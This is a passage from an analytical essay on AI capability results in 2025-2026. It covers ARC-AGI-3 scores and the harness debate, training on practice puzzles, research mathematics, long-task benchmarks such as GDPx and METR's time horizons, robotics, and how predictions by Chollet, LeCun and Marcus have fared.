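| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
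| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, software suited to OpenAI's models | 99.9% |

By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. The results list gives one score per model. GPT-6's listed score matches the higher of Astra's two scores, so the November figures probably also come from software suited to each company's models.

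ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI used ARC Prize's records to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores. If that estimate is about right, Astra's score of 62.7% was already higher than the average tester's.

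The scoring method explains some of the steep rise, but apparently not most of it. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* quotes a critic who thought the method was designed to produce low scores. A model that finished every level with five times as many actions as people would get only 4%, which looks like near-total failure. But ARC Prize found that once leading models understand how a game works, they generally need about as many actions as people do, so scores rise mainly because models understand more games.

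### How much credit belongs to the surrounding software

To play a game, a language model needs a program called a harness, which sends it each new picture as text, reads its reply and carries out the chosen action. The harness also determines how much the model can remember.

OpenAI objected in July 2026 that the official harness limited its models' performance. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, it deleted the oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had access to its recent moves and some brief notes but not its earlier plans.

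OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it used a standard method without company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes results for two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, and the Provider Adapter uses the memory features each company built for its own models.

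| Model and games | Official harness | With the company's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Memory matters a great deal. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. At that setting there is presumably little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably comes from a fuller record of the game.

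But the headline goes too far. The table also lets us compare two networks with roughly the same software around them, a comparison missing from Marcus's argument about Claude Code. With similar memory features, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% in July, on easier games. In the official harness it scored 7.8% on the private games where Astra later scored 62.7%. Most of the improvement between July and September must therefore have come from the network. The memory features contain no knowledge of the games, and they let the network use what it has already worked out.

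A harness with built-in strategies is different. Chollet argues that if people have to design elaborate prompts and tools before a model performs well, the intelligence is theirs. ARC Prize's own tests support him. A harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize also released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves.

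In another harness, which let it run programs, Astra also wrote its own tools for individual games. For the maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, another to deal with combat and a third to predict the patrols. It also invented compact notes such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Marcus and Chollet have long argued that intelligence needs explicit symbols or programs. Here a trained network produced both for itself when it needed them. This supports their view that symbols are useful but weakens the case that engineers must build them in.

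### Whether practice explains the scores

Models can become good at a test by practising thousands of similar problems, even if nobody leaks the hidden questions. A developer can have a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few hidden puzzles will be very different from everything the model has practised.

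ARC Prize believes this happened with its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. One piece of evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC's files use this code for colours, but ARC Prize's instructions mentioned neither the code nor the test. The model must have encountered a lot of ARC material, although this does not show that it had practised on synthetic puzzles. In an interview quoted in a forum thread, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet called the companies' approach "preemptive brute forcing" and expected the same to happen with ARC-AGI-3, at greater cost.

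The scores on the two tests fit his explanation of ARC-AGI-2. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on the grids but 7.8% on the games. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the grids and 2.55% on the games. If the high grid scores came from a general ability to handle anything new, the game scores would probably be higher. But the games are also harder because the player has to explore and remember, so practice may not explain the whole gap.

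ARC Prize deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones. It treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. Companies could still have built their own games for practice, and outsiders cannot easily check whether they did. But Astra could not have learned from such practice where the walls are in an unseen maze or which key opens a door. At most, it could have learned how to explore an unfamiliar game and test guesses about it. People who have played many video games learn new ones faster for the same reason, and we would still say that they are learning.

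By ARC Prize's measure, Astra learned faster than people. In the Provider Adapter, at its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and if efficiency is measured in actions, that definition no longer separates people from machines on this test. People are still more efficient in terms of money. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. These figures exclude the cost of training the model and of raising the testers.

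The results are strong evidence against the claim that networks can solve only problems nearly the same as ones they have seen before. They are weaker evidence about ordinary work, because each game has fixed rules and a definite way to win. ARC Prize says the test does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

### Research mathematics

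Mathematics offers harder problems that also have definite answers. FrontierMath, a collection commissioned by the research institute Epoch AI, contains original problems whose answers a program can check. The most difficult, Tier 4, are meant to challenge research mathematicians. The best model solved about 5% when Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for Astra on a corrected version.

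OpenAI paid for the collection and has had access to many of its problems, although it agreed not to train on them. Epoch withheld the solutions to some of the problems from OpenAI. Astra got only about one problem in 43 wrong, so it must have solved nearly all of the problems with withheld solutions. Leaked solutions therefore cannot explain the result. But a correct final answer does not guarantee sound reasoning, and models have had a lot of practice at mathematics because it is easy to check.

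Open problems are a better test of originality, because no solution exists for a model to have memorized. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been working on since the 1970s. The conjecture is about networks of points and lines that stay connected when any one line is removed. It holds that every such network has a set of closed loops that together use each line exactly twice. In a cube, the outlines of the six faces form such a set, because each edge borders two faces. The hard part is proving that such loops exist for every network of this kind, including those that nobody can draw on a surface as neatly as a cube.

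A problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing them, replied that the model had found published solutions he did not know about. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but a very good search engine could do it. Google DeepMind researchers then tried a Gemini-based system on 700 problems marked as open on the site. They reported in early 2026 that it had dealt with 13. Eight of these already had solutions in the literature, and the solutions to the other five appeared to be new.

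In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the previous ones. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the Lean version states the intended theorem, and OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. But if even a modest share of the manuscripts contain new and correct theorems, that would be hard to reconcile with the view that networks only retrieve answers.

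### Longer and less tidy work

To explain why models do so well in some areas, the ARC-AGI-3 paper argues that current reasoning models can automate work in a field if they know enough about it and a program can check their results exactly. It says that human reasoning, by contrast, is not tied to knowledge of a field. That is an exaggeration, since people reason much better about whether beer drinkers are of legal age than about abstract cards with the same logic. But the explanation usefully predicts that models will do worse where nobody can easily check the work.

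GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis published on 2 November 2026, covers long tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law. Each task has an eight-hour limit. In finance, the model may have to find what it needs among thousands of files. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and Astra with 9.6%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

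These results are far below the 97% to 100% that the best models score on ARC-AGI-3. Safety filters stopped Opus and Astra from doing certain tasks, so some of the failures do not reflect a lack of ability. Astra comes first if cybersecurity, biology and alignment are excluded. The companies that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI developers, so they benefit if models appear to need more of it. Measuring how far 12% is from human level would also require the scores of professionals given the same files and the same eight hours. Still, the low scores in law and finance are to be expected if the ARC-AGI-3 paper's explanation is right.

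Models do better at operating ordinary computer software, which OSWorld 2.0 tests. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6%, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its estimated time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40. Astra still failed to earn more than a quarter of the available credit. These tasks are among the easier ones to train for, because developers can build practice versions of common programs.

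*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) found a similar division in research work. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended much the same way. Two questions are a very small sample, and researchers may judge other people's answers to their own questions harshly. Still, the result fits a pattern in which models are better at carrying out experiments than at deciding what the experiments establish.

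Reliability is a separate problem. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time. Its May 2026 estimate was at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the latest figures are imprecise.

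Completing half of the tasks is also a low standard for most jobs. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. If it has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task, it has a 90% chance only on tasks of up to about 2.4 hours, and a 99% chance on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. Real mistakes are not spread so evenly, and a model that checks its work can recover from some of them. Still, a system can complete impressive projects and be too unreliable to work unsupervised.

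### Robots in factories and homes

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November 2026. This is more demanding than a laboratory demonstration, but the same kinds of parts appear in much the same place all day, which suits a system that learns from repetition. One failure in 25 could also require frequent help.

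An unfamiliar home is a better test of handling novelty because each kitchen has different cupboards, lighting and clutter. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots controlled by its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside its training data, though they still made many mistakes. The model did better in new homes when it had trained on a wider variety of homes. Practice therefore explains much of this success too, but what the model learned transferred to new places. That result is now old for this field, and a factory success rate from 2026 does not measure how much robots have since improved in homes.

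### What the sceptics predicted

LeCun made one of the clearest failed predictions about language models in a January 2022 podcast. He said that text does not explain what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn it. Chatbots could answer that question within a year or so. His broader claim, that language models will not reach human level without a better grasp of the physical world, has not been tested as directly. In September 2026 he still called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy.

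Chollet's predictions have a mixed record. He was right that larger language models would not solve his puzzles merely by training on more text, and that companies could raise ARC-AGI-3 scores quickly if they tried. But in a February 2026 post quoted by a Hacker News user, he expected a model to reach the top of the test's scale in "about one year", but it took about seven months.

But Knoop and Chollet had also said in 2024 that deep learning was not enough to beat the original test. Reasoning models, which are trained networks, have now reached 98.5% on it. When o3 first did well in December 2024, Chollet suggested that it was in effect searching for programs written in ordinary language. If so, he was right about the need for search but wrong to expect that engineers would have to add it separately.

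Chollet also said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by drawing money and attention to language models, which he considered a dead end. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* still presented this as his view in 2026. Nobody can test whether OpenAI delayed progress without knowing what would have happened otherwise, but it is harder to maintain that language models are a dead end now that their descendants have beaten three versions of his test.

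ARC Prize admits that, before releasing ARC-AGI-3, it wrongly expected models to need many more actions than people even when they completed a game. Astra did not. ARC Prize still declines to call Astra AGI, a position that Lukas Donkers, a designer of the games, had explained before Astra's result. He told Push to Talk, in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, that saturating the test would not mean AGI had arrived, although failing it showed that AGI had not. In an article on Astra that Chollet reviewed, ARC Prize calls the model "a noticeable step-function change" and says it is considering how to test open-ended innovation next.

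Marcus also disputed that Astra was AGI, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in September. In 2022 he had offered Elon Musk a bet on five tasks, saying he would lose if AI could do three of them by 2029. The tasks were to explain what is happening in a film, answer questions about a novel, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, translate mathematicians' proofs into a form that a computer can check, and cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen. OpenAI's Lean proofs suggest that AI is at least close to doing the mathematical task. Cooking is likely to take longer, because developers cannot generate millions of real kitchens and no program can judge how food tastes.
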